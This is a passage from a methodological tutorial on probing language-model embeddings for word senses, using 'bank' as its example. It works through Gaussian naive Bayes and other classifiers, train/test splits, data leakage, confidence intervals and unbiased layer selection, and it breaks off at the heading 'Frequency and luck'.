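In the first few layers, the last piece's vector may not yet represent the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the whole word can usually be decoded from this vector after three to five layers, though some words need up to fifteen. For 23% of words with several pieces, decoding never succeeded. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that in two Llama models, the last piece's vector also loses information about the individual pieces in early layers. *Inside the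 LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced the assembly in Llama2-7B to layer 1, where attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the small network that follows combines it with the last piece's own vector. Layer 1 is earlier than the three to five layers above, but the two results measure different things, since a model could combine the pieces before a decoder can name the word. A sense probe's low score on split words in the first few layers may therefore only mean that the model has not finished putting the word together.

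### Which layer to save

A single pass through the model produces the vectors at every layer, so the researcher has little reason to save only one layer. In standard BERT, the vectors for 200 occurrences at layer 0 and the twelve layers above it contain about two million numbers and take up about 8 megabytes. The researcher can then choose a layer using the training sentences alone.

The last layer is a common default but not always a good one. In a left-to-right model, it is used to predict the next piece. *Decoding silent reading* therefore used layer 20 of Llama's 32, assuming that the final layer reflects expectations about the next piece more than a middle one does. The last layer can also be a poor choice in other kinds of model. Teglia and colleagues found that DeBERTa-v3 lost about 15 points between its middle layers and its last.

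"The vector at layer 7" can mean more than one thing. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* distinguishes three vectors within each BERT layer: the output of self-attention, the activations inside the small network, and the layer's final output. Researchers normally mean the final output, which is also what common software libraries return.

### Clues that come too late

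In "the bank by the river", the clue to the sense of "bank" comes after the word, so a left-to-right model can't use it when computing the vector at "bank". At every layer, that vector is the same as in "the bank by the station".

This limits how well a probe can score on a left-to-right model. Suppose that nothing before "bank" indicates its sense in 10 of the 40 invented test sentences, and that 7 of those 10 are financial and 3 are river. The probe does best on those ten by always answering "financial", which gets seven right. If it also got the other 30 right, it would score 37 out of 40, or 92.5%. Its balanced accuracy would be 87.5%, because it would miss a quarter of the river sentences. BERT doesn't have this limit. Marques and colleagues therefore warn against taking a left-to-right model's lower score as evidence of weaker sensitivity to context unless the comparison controls for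 the word's position.

The cleanest remedy is to use sentences in which the clue comes before "bank", such as "They pulled the canoe up onto the bank". Including any preceding text also helps. A researcher could instead take the vector at the end of the sentence, but the probe then tests a summary of the sentence rather than the representation of "bank". A researcher could also enter the sentence twice and save the vector at the second "bank", where the model can attend to "river" in the first copy. That shows what the model can compute with a second pass over the sentence, which is not quite what it computes in ordinary use.

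### Rescaling the coordinates

The coordinates of a transformer's vectors can differ widely in spread, and in a distance calculation those with a large spread count for most. The usual correction is to standardise each coordinate $j$:

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - m_j}{s_j}$$

where $m_j$ and $s_j$ are its mean and standard deviation. The researcher should compute both on the 160 training sentences and apply the same values to the 40 test sentences. Otherwise the test sentences have helped to shape the features on which they are tested.

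Standardising can change the predictions of a nearest-centroid or nearest-neighbour classifier, and of logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights. It doesn't affect Gaussian naive Bayes, because the fitted means and standard deviations scale with each coordinate, except through a tiny constant that some software adds to the variances.

Dividing each vector by its own length is a separate operation that requires no estimates from the training data. It can change the predictions of every classifier in this section, including naive Bayes. Marques and colleagues compare vectors by angle because length also depends on things like a piece's frequency and its position in the text.

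### Gaussian naive Bayes

Naive Bayes was used to classify word senses before contextual embeddings existed. *A Simple Approach to Building Ensembles of Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, from 2000, describes a word's context as a list of yes/no features, each recording whether a particular word, say "water", occurs within a certain distance. The classifier counts how often each feature occurs with each sense and multiplies the resulting probabilities, under the "naive" assumption that the features are independent once the sense is known. The Gaussian version keeps this assumption but replaces the yes/no features with vector coordinates and the counts with normal distributions.

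Let sense 1 be financial and sense 2 river. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sense $s$ given the vector $x$ is proportional to

$$P(s) \prod_{j} p(x_j \mid s)$$

where $P(s)$ is the prior, the share of training sentences with that sense. In the invented example the priors are $112/160 = 0.7$ and $48/160 = 0.3$. Each $p(x_j \mid s)$ is a normal density with mean $\mu_{sj}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{sj}$, which the classifier estimates from the training vectors of that sense. Training consists of nothing more than this.

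Dividing the expression for sense 1 by the one for sense 2 and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-odds:

$$L(x) = \log\frac{P(1)}{P(2)} + \sum_j \left[ \log\frac{\sigma_{2j}}{\sigma_{1j}} + \frac{(x_j - \mu_{2j})^2}{2\sigma_{2j}^2} - \frac{(x_j - \mu_{1j})^2}{2\sigma_{1j}^2} \right]$$

The classifier outputs "financial" if $L(x)$ is positive and "river" if it is negative. Each coordinate of $x$ adds a term to $L(x)$ that does not depend on the other coordinates.

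Two coordinates are enough to work through by hand. Suppose that training gave these invented values:

| | Financial | River |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1: mean, standard deviation | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Coordinate 2: mean, standard deviation | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |

A new "bank" has the vector $(-0.5,\ 2)$. The prior contributes $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ in favour of the financial sense. Coordinate 1 contributes

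$$\frac{(-0.5+1)^2}{2} - \frac{(-0.5-1)^2}{2} = 0.125 - 1.125 = -1.00$$

and coordinate 2 contributes

$$\log 2 + \frac{(2-1)^2}{2 \times 4} - \frac{(2-0)^2}{2} = 0.69 + 0.125 - 2 = -1.18$$

The total is $-1.33$, so the classifier answers "river", with a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.33})$, or about 79%.

### When the rule is linear and when it is not

If a coordinate has the same standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in both senses, as coordinate 1 does here, the squares of $x_j$ cancel. When this holds for every coordinate, the log-odds become a weighted sum:

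$$L(x) = \log\frac{P(1)}{P(2)} + \sum_j w_j \left( x_j - \frac{\mu_{1j} + \mu_{2j}}{2} \right), \qquad w_j = \frac{\mu_{1j} - \mu_{2j}}{\sigma_j^2}$$

The boundary between the senses is then flat, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. A coordinate gets a large weight if the two senses' averages on it are far apart compared with its spread.

With unequal standard deviations, a term in $x_j^2$ remains, with the coefficient $\frac{1}{2}(1/\sigma_{2j}^2 - 1/\sigma_{1j}^2)$, and the boundary is curved. On coordinate 2, for example, a value of 2 favours the river sense and a value of 0 favours the financial sense, but a value of −4 favours the river sense again, by 4.18. Although −4 is closer to the financial average than to the river average, river vectors are more spread out on this coordinate, so extreme values in either direction are more likely to come from the river sense.

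A good score from Gaussian naive Bayes therefore does not prove that a linear classifier could find the sense. In an extreme case, ten independent coordinates might each average 0 for both senses, with standard deviations of 1 for financial and 3 for river. If the senses are equally frequent, naive Bayes is right 99% of the time. No linear rule exceeds 62%, because every weighted sum of the coordinates has the same average in both senses and differs only in spread. A milder version of this could well happen with real sentences if one sense occurs mostly in stock phrases and the other in varied contexts. Standard software such as scikit-learn fits separate variances for each sense, so a researcher who wants to claim linear decodability should also fit a version with shared variances, or logistic regression.

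### What the independence assumption costs

Coordinates of real vectors are correlated, and naive Bayes cannot represent this, which can greatly reduce its accuracy. Suppose two coordinates have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9 within each sense, and the averages of the senses are one unit apart on coordinate 1 and equal on coordinate 2. Naive Bayes gives coordinate 2 no weight, since its distribution is the same for both senses. If the senses are equally frequent, it places its threshold halfway between the averages on coordinate 1 and is right with probability $\Phi(0.5) = 69\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

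Yet coordinate 2 is useful because it shares most of coordinate 1's variation, so subtracting a multiple of it removes noise. The difference $x_1 - 0.9x_2$ has a variance of only $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, or a standard deviation of 0.436, while the averages remain one unit apart. Linear discriminant analysis models the correlations, so it finds this combination and is right with probability $\Phi(0.5/0.436) = 87\%$.

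Sometimes two senses differ only in the correlation between coordinates. Suppose both coordinates have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both senses, but their correlation is $+0.9$ in one sense and $-0.9$ in the other. Each coordinate by itself has the same distribution in both senses, so naive Bayes does no better than chance. A classifier that checks whether the coordinates have the same sign is right 86% of the time.

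These failures depend on the choice of axes. Replacing $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ rotates the axes by 45 degrees and makes the coordinates independent within each sense in both examples. Naive Bayes then rises from 69% to 87% in one and from chance to 86% in the other. The rotation doesn't change the information in the vectors, so a low score from naive Bayes may mean only that the model's coordinates are poorly aligned with the sense. Principal component analysis, which rotates data to its directions of greatest variance, would come close to the right rotation in the 69% example. It would not help when the correlations have opposite signs in the two senses, because they cancel when the senses are pooled.

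Correlation also distorts the probabilities, even when it doesn't change the predictions. Naive Bayes treats each coordinate as new evidence, so if many coordinates reflect the same clue in the sentence, it counts that clue many times. Suppose that all 768 coordinates have unit variance and the same difference between the averages, and that each pair has a correlation of just 0.1. The log-odds from naive Bayes are then too large by a factor of $1 + 767 \times 0.1 = 77.7$. A vector for which the true odds are 2 to 1 gets odds of more than $10^{23}$ to 1. If the senses are equally frequent, this doesn't affect the accuracy, since multiplying the log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign.

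The predictions can also change when the senses differ in frequency. The sum counts the prior once and the evidence from the vector 77.7 times, so the classifier behaves almost as if the senses were equally common. For the invented data, this would lower plain accuracy somewhat, though it might raise balanced accuracy.

A probability of 99.99% from naive Bayes is therefore poor evidence that a sentence is clear. Researchers who need usable probabilities can recalibrate them with Platt scaling, which passes the classifier's score $f(x)$ through $1/(1 + e^{A f(x) + B})$. They fit $A$ and $B$ on examples held out from the classifier's training.

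### How the alternatives compare

A nearest-centroid classifier that uses Euclidean distance is naive Bayes with equal priors and a single variance for all coordinates, so the boundary between any two senses is flat. Teglia and colleagues compare angles instead, which also gives a flat boundary, but one that passes through the origin. Their scores are therefore evidence about how well a linear classifier can separate the senses.

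Logistic regression also fits a flat boundary, but it adjusts the weights directly to predict the labels, without assuming any distribution for the vectors. A linear support vector machine makes no such assumption either, and finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between the senses. Linear discriminant analysis assumes that each sense has a normal distribution and that both have the same variances and correlations. Quadratic discriminant analysis lets these differ by fitting a full Gaussian to each sense, which makes the boundary curved.

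The nearest-neighbour method fits no parameters. It finds the training vectors closest to the new one and chooses the most common sense among them. With enough data it can follow a boundary of any shape, including one that divides a sense into many small clumps, so a high score does not show that the vectors for a sense form one group. Some methods called nearest-neighbour are nearest-centroid classifiers. In those that *LMMS Reloaded* describes for word senses, the neighbours are often averages of a sense's vectors.

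The table shows how many numbers each method fits for two senses and 768 coordinates. It also shows the accuracy each method would reach on the examples above with unlimited training data and equally frequent senses.

| Classifier | Numbers fitted | Correlation 0.9, averages apart | Correlations +0.9 and −0.9 | Ten coordinates, spreads 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 1,536 | 69% | 50% | 50% |
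| Gaussian naive Bayes | 3,073 | 69% | 50% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 769 | 87% | 50% | 50% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 296,833 | 87% | 50% | 50% |
| Full Gaussians | 592,129 | 87% | 86% | 99% |
| Nearest neighbours (many) | none | 87% | 86% | 99% |

Naive Bayes estimates an average and a variance per coordinate for each of the two senses, plus one prior. Full Gaussians replace each sense's 768 variances with $768 \times 769 / 2 = 295{,}296$ variances and covariances.

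Full Gaussians look best in the table only because the table assumes unlimited data. The invented training set has 48 river sentences, and 48 vectors vary in at most 47 independent directions. In the other 721, the estimated variance is zero, so the density can't be computed. Linear discriminant analysis has the same problem, even though it pools all 160 sentences. Both methods need an adjustment that moves the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one. Logistic regression has few weights, but it can still perfectly separate almost any 160 vectors in 768 dimensions, whatever their labels, so it needs its penalty on large weights. For naive Bayes, 48 examples are enough to estimate the variances, which is a good reason to use it on small datasets.

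In an experiment on BERT, a linear classifier and a distance-based one performed differently on the same vectors. For *Untangling homonym representations in BERT, Part 2* (2021), the blogger dmossing collected uses of "pack" from film and television subtitles and labelled them by hand as noun or verb. To test the case of plentiful data, dmossing trained a linear classifier on half of the examples. For scarce data, dmossing measured how often a "pack" vector lies closer to a random example of its own class than to a random example of the other. *Untangling homonym representations in BERT, Part 1* explains that this equals the average success of a classifier that has seen only one example of each class. Both measures range from 0.5 at chance to 1.

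At BERT's input, where the vectors for "pack" differ only by the word's position in the sentence, the linear classifier and the distance measure both scored close to 0.5. When dmossing joined the input vectors of the two neighbouring words to that of "pack", the linear classifier reached 1, while the distance measure rose to just over 0.6. The neighbouring words were therefore enough for a perfect linear score before BERT had done any processing. From the first layer's output onward, the linear classifier was nearly perfect on the vector for "pack" alone. The distance measure rose over the first few layers and then levelled off. Four other words showed a similar pattern.

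This is one blogger's analysis of a few words, and telling nouns from verbs is easier than telling senses apart. Still, it shows that a linear classifier's score can reach its maximum at such an early layer that it can't be used to measure what the later layers do.

### Gaussian probes in published work

Few word-sense studies seem to use Gaussian naive Bayes by name. Most use centroids, nearest neighbours, logistic regression or support vector machines. One exception is Dahlberg and Olin's (2020) master's thesis on fashion vocabulary, *Unsupervised Word-Sense Disambiguation for Product Description Texts*. It distinguished senses by their translations, so that "jacket" has one sense where the Swedish text has "jacka" and another where it has "kavaj". For each of 69 words, Dahlberg and Olin chose among nearest neighbours, support vector machines, random forests (which combine many decision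 trees) and Gaussian naive Bayes. The average accuracy was 91.97%, against 58.35% for always choosing the most frequent sense. Since the classifier varied from word to word, this average doesn't show how well naive Bayes did.

Dahlberg and Olin also tried self-training, in which a classifier labels new sentences, keeps its highest-confidence labels, and trains on them. Having this option added only 0.1 points to their best results. Self-training would be risky with naive Bayes, because an overconfident classifier keeps many wrong labels.

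The best-known Gaussian probe comes from Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. They used full Gaussians, not naive Bayes, to find which coordinates of a vector encode grammatical properties such as tense and number, rather than word senses. An ordinary neural probe would have to be retrained for every set of coordinates, and they estimated that even a step-by-step search for the best 50 of BERT's 768 would take around 38,000 training runs. A full Gaussian avoids the retraining because deleting the other coordinates from its mean and covariance matrix gives the distribution of any subset. They added a Bayesian prior to keep the estimates usable when coordinates outnumber examples.

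Across 36 languages, about 35 coordinates captured most of what the probe could find in BERT's last layer, compared with about 10 for fastText's static vectors. Two coordinates largely separated the English present and past tenses. On Latin, the probe averaged slightly over 65%, but so did always choosing the most frequent value, which shows why baselines matter.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledged that the vectors are unlikely to follow a Gaussian distribution. Adding a coordinate can't remove information, but their estimate of how much information the coordinates carry began to fall after a certain number of coordinates because the probe modelled the additional ones badly. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) call this a major limitation of the method in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*. They replaced the Gaussians with a linear probe that trains on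 many random subsets of coordinates at once, and it generally recovered more information across 29 combinations of language and grammatical property. The non-linear probes they tried had a modest advantage over the linear one.

Gaussian naive Bayes shares this weakness, and the squares in its log-odds make extreme values very influential. Suppose that a coordinate has the same average in both senses but standard deviations of 1 and 1.2. A vector that lies 10 units from the average on that coordinate adds 15 to the log-odds of the sense with the larger spread, which multiplies the odds by more than three million. With 112 and 48 training examples, a difference in spread of that size would arise by chance in about one coordinate in seven, even if the true spreads were equal and the values normal. A few coordinates with occasional extreme values could therefore outweigh hundreds of coordinates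 without them.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, made the most direct comparison of Gaussian and linear probes. They trained both on multilingual BERT in 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, adding coordinates to each probe's input in seven orders. The Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate in six of the seven orders when the probes used 10 coordinates, and in five when they used 50 or 150.

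The Gaussian probe was also better at learning arbitrary labels, which suggests that it was partly memorising words and makes its advantage less impressive. In some combinations, its accuracy fell as it received more coordinates, at times to below that of always choosing the most frequent value, while the linear probe remained stable. Antverg and Belinkov attribute these failures to properties for which few or no informative coordinates are normally distributed. If Gaussian naive Bayes scores badly on word senses, the researcher should therefore try logistic regression on the same vectors before concluding that the sense is missing.

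## Dividing the data into training and test sets

A probe's accuracy on its own training sentences is no evidence that the vectors encode sense. A flat boundary in $d$ dimensions can produce every two-way labelling of $d + 1$ points, as long as the points are in general position (roughly, not lined up by coincidence). On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate three such points however someone colours them, but not always four. In 768 dimensions the limit is 769 points, and the invented training set has only 160. Beyond the limit, Cover's theorem gives the probability that a flat boundary can produce a random labelling of $N$ points:

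$$P = 2^{1-N} \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

With $d = 768$, this probability is still one half at 1,538 points.

If the researcher had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, logistic regression with a weak enough penalty would still classify all 160 training sentences correctly. A nearest-centroid classifier can't fit every labelling, but it would get about 99% of the training sentences right even if the vectors were pure noise with 768 independent coordinates, because each vector is included in the average for its own sense and shifts that average towards it.

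Real probes behave the same way. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that a linear support vector machine fitted small training sets without error in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, which would fit its training data perfectly with or without a real signal. Only accuracy on held-out examples counts as evidence, and what it shows depends on which examples the researcher holds out.

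### What each split can show

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise researchers to decide which unit of data will be new when someone uses the classifier, and to hold out that unit for testing. They write mainly about medical data, where the unit is often a patient. Few people use sense probes in practice, so here the unit depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

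| Held-out test data | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Random occurrences | The probe works on more sentences from the same documents |
| Random occurrences, duplicates removed | The same, without credit for recognising repeated text |
| Whole documents | The probe works on new documents of the same kind |
| Sentences with companion words missing from training | The probe doesn't depend on those particular words |
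| A different corpus | The probe works on another kind of text, labelled by other people |
| Unseen words | The vectors encode a category that many words share |

A random split is the easiest to make and supports the narrowest claim. Suppose the 200 invented sentences come from 50 documents, four from each, and each document uses "bank" in only one sense. After a random split into 160 training and 40 test sentences, more than 99% of the test sentences have at least one sentence from their own document in the training set. The probe can then do well by identifying the document from its topic, names or style and repeating the label it learned there. Repeating the random split many times gives a steadier average but doesn't remove this problem because, as Baygin and colleagues point out, a stable estimate can still measure the wrong thing.

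Removing duplicates prevents the most obvious overlap between the training and test sets, such as a stock sentence that a website repeats on every page. For a left-to-right model, the check should compare only the text up to and including "bank". If the researcher enters sentences one at a time, all sentences that begin "The bank" therefore count as duplicates.

Holding out whole documents is called a grouped split, and it is probably the best default for word senses. A plain random split of the invented data puts 12 river sentences in the test set on average, but the number could easily be anywhere from 7 to 17, so researchers usually stratify, or fix the proportion of each sense. With a grouped split, they can only fix the proportions approximately, because each document has to stay whole.

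New documents may still contain the same clues. If most river sentences mention "river" and many financial ones mention "loan", a probe can succeed on new documents by detecting traces of those two words in the vector for "bank". The researcher can train on sentences without either word and test on sentences that contain one. A good score then shows that the probe doesn't need to have seen those words, although it may still rely on topic, since the model has probably learned that "canoe" and "river" belong together. (A classifier that gets only the text is a more direct check on this.)

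Some versions of the test are harder. *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset called "Fool Me If You Can", in which some sentences contain adjectives that suit the intended sense of a word and others contain adjectives that suit the opposite sense. For example, a sentence about a savings bank might call it "muddy". The paper also uses the dataset as a separate corpus, testing its language models on it without training them on any of its sentences.

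A drop in accuracy on a different corpus is hard to interpret. The second corpus may divide the senses differently, so that some correct predictions count as errors. It may also contain the senses in different proportions, in which case a prior of 70% for "financial" from the first corpus would be wrong. A researcher should look at a sample of the errors before concluding that the probe learned something peculiar to the first corpus.

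A probe that distinguishes the two senses of "bank" can't be tested on unseen words, because a word like "bat" has neither sense. Testing on unseen words is possible when the labels are categories that many words share, such as "animal". *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) trained a separate yes/no probe for each of 34 such categories. A probe for "animal" can be trained on "chicken" and "lamb", then tested on sentences where "bat" means the animal and sentences where it means the sports equipment. If the probe succeeds, that is evidence that the model represents animals in a similar way across words, which a score on "bank" alone could not show.

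The data has to be split by lemma, the dictionary form of a word. Otherwise, "dog" could be in the training set and "dogs" in the test set. When an example involves two words, splitting by lemma can mean discarding data. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes probes for relations such as the one between "body" and "leg". Pairs with one lemma in the training group and the other in the test group were discarded.

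### When related examples fall on both sides

Leakage occurs when information about the test examples reaches the training set. It raises a score most when related examples share a label, as sentences from one document usually do. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) analyzes this effect for radio signals from drones, where researchers cut a few long recordings into many short segments. All segments of a recording have the same label, so a classifier can learn which recording a segment comes from instead of what kind of drone sent it. If the segments cluster tightly by recording, the task reduces to separating the recordings, and Cover's theorem applies to the number of recordings. When there are fewer recordings than dimensions, a linear classifier can memorize every recording's label.

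In Shulman's simulation, the best possible accuracy on a new recording was about 65%. As the differences between recordings grew, a random forest's balanced accuracy rose from 63% to 100% under a random split but fell from 62% to 49% under a split by recording. On real signals from two types of drone, holding out whole recordings reduced macro-F1 from 0.74 to 0.46, which is chance level.

The argument also applies to documents, since 50 documents are far fewer than 769. The effect is probably smaller, though, because two sentences from the same article have much less in common than two slices of one radio recording, so their vectors are unlikely to cluster as tightly.

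Information can leak from the training set to the test set when they contain different forms of the same word. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, trained probes to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They used vectors from the matrix with which the model scores possible next tokens. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token and contains no contextual embeddings, so their result concerns word types, not senses in context. Under a random split, 1,199 of the 3,249 positive test tokens (37%) had a variant of the same lemma in the training set, such as "Dog" for "dog". When they kept all variants of a lemma on the same side of the split, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.841.

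The median drop is small for so much overlap, but accuracy in one category fell to chance. WordNet's category of relation nouns had only 24 pieces from 14 lemmas, and its accuracy under the grouped split was exactly 0.500 throughout the model's training. Its higher accuracy under the other split had come entirely from variants of the same word appearing in both sets. At two early points in training, the typical difference between the splits was at most 0.005, presumably because the rows for "dog" and "Dog" were not yet similar enough for training on one to help classify the other.

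Leakage can also lower a score. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe to detect when a text contradicts what a model has learned, which is also a different task from identifying word senses. The examples came in pairs of near-identical texts with opposite labels. A random split often put one text in the training set and its partner in the test set, so the training example most similar to the test text had the opposite label. At layer 8 of a Qwen model, accuracy was 0.244, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Keeping both texts of each pair in the same set raised it to 0.56.

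Sense researchers could easily create the same problem by writing minimal pairs, such as "She walked to the bank to fish" and "She walked to the bank to pay". Accuracy well below chance on balanced data is a good reason to look for such pairs. Yen also concludes that held-out accuracy from a leaky split is no basis for choosing a layer.

Grouping sometimes barely changes a probe's score. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Holding out whole problems, with all their variants, changed AUROC by at most 0.003 in five model configurations. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) compared models trained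 to give correct or incorrect answers. Grouping by question lowered AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models, and the largest drop was 0.019.

Neither result is very reassuring for word senses. Both studies had examples with both labels for the same problem or question, so a classifier couldn't predict the label just by recognising the problem or question. Their scores were also close to the maximum, so the signal was strong enough to outweigh any misleading resemblance between near-copies. But when a document always uses "bank" in one sense, a classifier that recognises the document can predict the label without detecting the sense.

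The choice of split can also matter little on average but a lot in individual cases. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports probes that predict what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state of a random process after reading part of its output. Neighbouring positions in a sequence have similar answers, so a random split of positions leaks information from the training set into the test set. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median share of variation explained was 0.986 under a random split, 0.970 when the test positions formed one continuous block, and 0.976 on new sequences. But for one slowly changing process, the score for a Qwen model fell from 0.88 under the random split to 0.64 on the continuous block and 0.74 on new sequences.

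How much a leak raises accuracy also depends on the classifier. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, classified the purchase records of two US states by product type. About 60% of the test records in a random split had the same text as a training record, because government offices keep buying the same things. The table shows accuracy at the finest level of classification, first under a random split and then under a split that keeps records with identical text together in either the training set or the test set.

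| Classifier | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 43.0% → 34.5% | 87.5% → 79.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 45.9% → 40.8% | 78.9% → 76.4% |
| Nearest centroid | 23.3% → 21.9% | 73.0% → 69.8% |
| Fine-tuned transformer | 43.8% → 40.4% | 87.1% → 83.0% |

The nearest-neighbour method loses most in both states, by 8 points or more. It simply finds the duplicate and copies its label. In a centroid classifier a duplicate is only one contribution to an average, so with 48 river sentences in training it would have a weight of 1/48. Naive Bayes loses more than the centroid classifier in California but less in Washington, so their order is not settled. (This version of naive Bayes works on word frequencies, not on normally distributed coordinates.)

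The Washington column also shows that a leak can change which method looks best. The nearest-neighbour method and the transformer are practically tied under the random split, but the transformer is 3.5 points ahead when duplicates are kept on the same side of the split. A leak could also distort a comparison of sense probes, and subtracting a standard correction from the leaky scores wouldn't fix it, because the right correction differs by method.

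### How precise 36 out of 40 is

Even a perfectly fair test of 40 sentences is imprecise. If the sentences are independent, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured accuracy, $n$ is the number of test sentences, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.9$ and $n = 40$, the interval runs from about 77% to 96%. That excludes 70%, the accuracy of always answering "financial", but it is wide enough that the probe could be mediocre or excellent. For the river sense alone, 9 correct out of 12 gives an interval from 47% to 91%.

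The interval is wider if the sentences share documents. When a probe misreads one sentence in an article, it will often misread the others too, so four sentences from one article contain less information than four from different articles. With $m$ sentences per document and a correlation of $\rho$ between the probe's successes within a document, the effective number of sentences is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

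Suppose the 40 test sentences come from ten documents, four from each, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The effective number of sentences is then 16, and the interval widens to about 67% to 98%. It now includes the majority baseline of 70%, so the researcher can no longer rule out that the probe is no better than that baseline. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about brain recordings. For a claim about new people, 600 segments from 30 people amount to 30 independent units.

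Since the correlation is usually unknown, a cluster bootstrap is more practical. The researcher draws ten documents at random, with replacement, from the ten in the test set, computes the accuracy on all their sentences, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, though ten documents are too few for it to be reliable. Clustering changes the interval little if nearly every group has one member. In Yen's test, 67 positive examples came from 63 people, and the interval for one AUROC was 0.866 to 0.939 with clustering and 0.863 to 0.940 without.

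Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the documents into five groups and trains five probes, each on four of the groups, then tests each probe on the group it wasn't trained on, so every sentence is tested exactly once. If the probes got 180 of the 200 sentences right, the Wilson interval would be 85% to 93%, still assuming the sentences are independent. This interval is slightly too narrow because the five probes share most of their training data. For the same reason, the spread of the five probes' scores is not a proper confidence interval, although papers often report it as one.

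### Choosing the layer without using the test set

A standard BERT model gives 13 vectors for each occurrence of "bank", one at layer 0 and one at each of its twelve layers. If we train a probe on each layer's vectors, test all 13 probes on the same 40 sentences, and report the best score, that score will be partly due to luck.

Suppose that there were 13 independent probes, each with a true accuracy of 70%. On 40 sentences, a single score has a standard deviation of

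$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 40} = 7.2 \text{ points}$$

The highest of 13 independent normal values is on average 1.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 13 probes would score about 82% on average. It would score 85% or more in roughly one experiment in four. Trying four classifiers at every layer would make 52 probes, and the best would average over 85%. With 400 test sentences, the best of 13 probes would average about 74%, so the problem is much smaller with large test sets.

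Probes on a real model's layers are far from independent. Each layer modifies the output of the one before it, and all the probes face the same test sentences, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The gain from choosing the best probe is therefore smaller than this calculation suggests. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing the layer without using the test data lowered accuracy by an average of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, with twelve layers per model. That experiment kept all examples of a word in the same fold.

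Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) found larger effects in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, which probed models of brain recordings rather than language. Choosing the layer by its test score raised the result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 cases, whether the best layer beat the model's final output depended on how they had chosen the layer. Some of their test sets included very few people, only four in one and two in another. A sense probe's test set is similarly small if its examples come from a handful of documents.

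The simplest remedy is to choose the layer by cross-validation within the training set and use the test set only once. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this for a 32-layer model, with folds that kept paired examples together. If the researcher fixes the layer in advance, for example because an earlier study found it best, the choice introduces no bias.

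Nested cross-validation combines this remedy with the use of every sentence for testing. For the invented data, it would work like this:

1. Divide the 50 documents into five groups and set one aside.
2. Within the other four groups, run an ordinary cross-validation for each of the 13 layers, and pick the layer with the highest average score.
3. Train a probe at that layer on all four groups and test it on the group set aside.
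4. Repeat this for each of the five groups, and combine the results.

If the inner cross-validation uses the four groups as its folds, this takes $5 \times (4 \times 13 + 1) = 265$ training runs, which naive Bayes can complete quickly. Any other choice that depends on the data, such as the classifier or the strength of a penalty, also belongs in step 2.

The five rounds may choose different layers, so the result measures the whole procedure of choosing a layer and training a probe on it, not the accuracy of any particular layer. The result can also be unstable when there are few documents. If the 60 river sentences come from 15 documents, each group contains only about three documents, and one unusual document can change which layer is chosen.

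*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares ordinary and nested cross-validation for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, but its results don't show that nesting is unnecessary. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC 0.005 higher than the nested version for one model and 0.026 lower for another. However, the ordinary version used a fixed number of dimensions, while the nested version chose the number each time. The ordinary score therefore could not have gained from choosing the best result, which is the bias that nesting is meant to remove. A fairer comparison would set the nested result against the highest score among all the settings tried.

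## Finding out where a high score comes from

Even with a clean split, the probe could have got 36 of the 40 test sentences right for several reasons. It may have found the sense in the vectors, or it may have relied on the frequency of the financial sense, the word "river" a few places away, or the plural "banks". Researchers test these explanations by giving another classifier some of the same information and comparing its score with the probe's.

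### Frequency and luck

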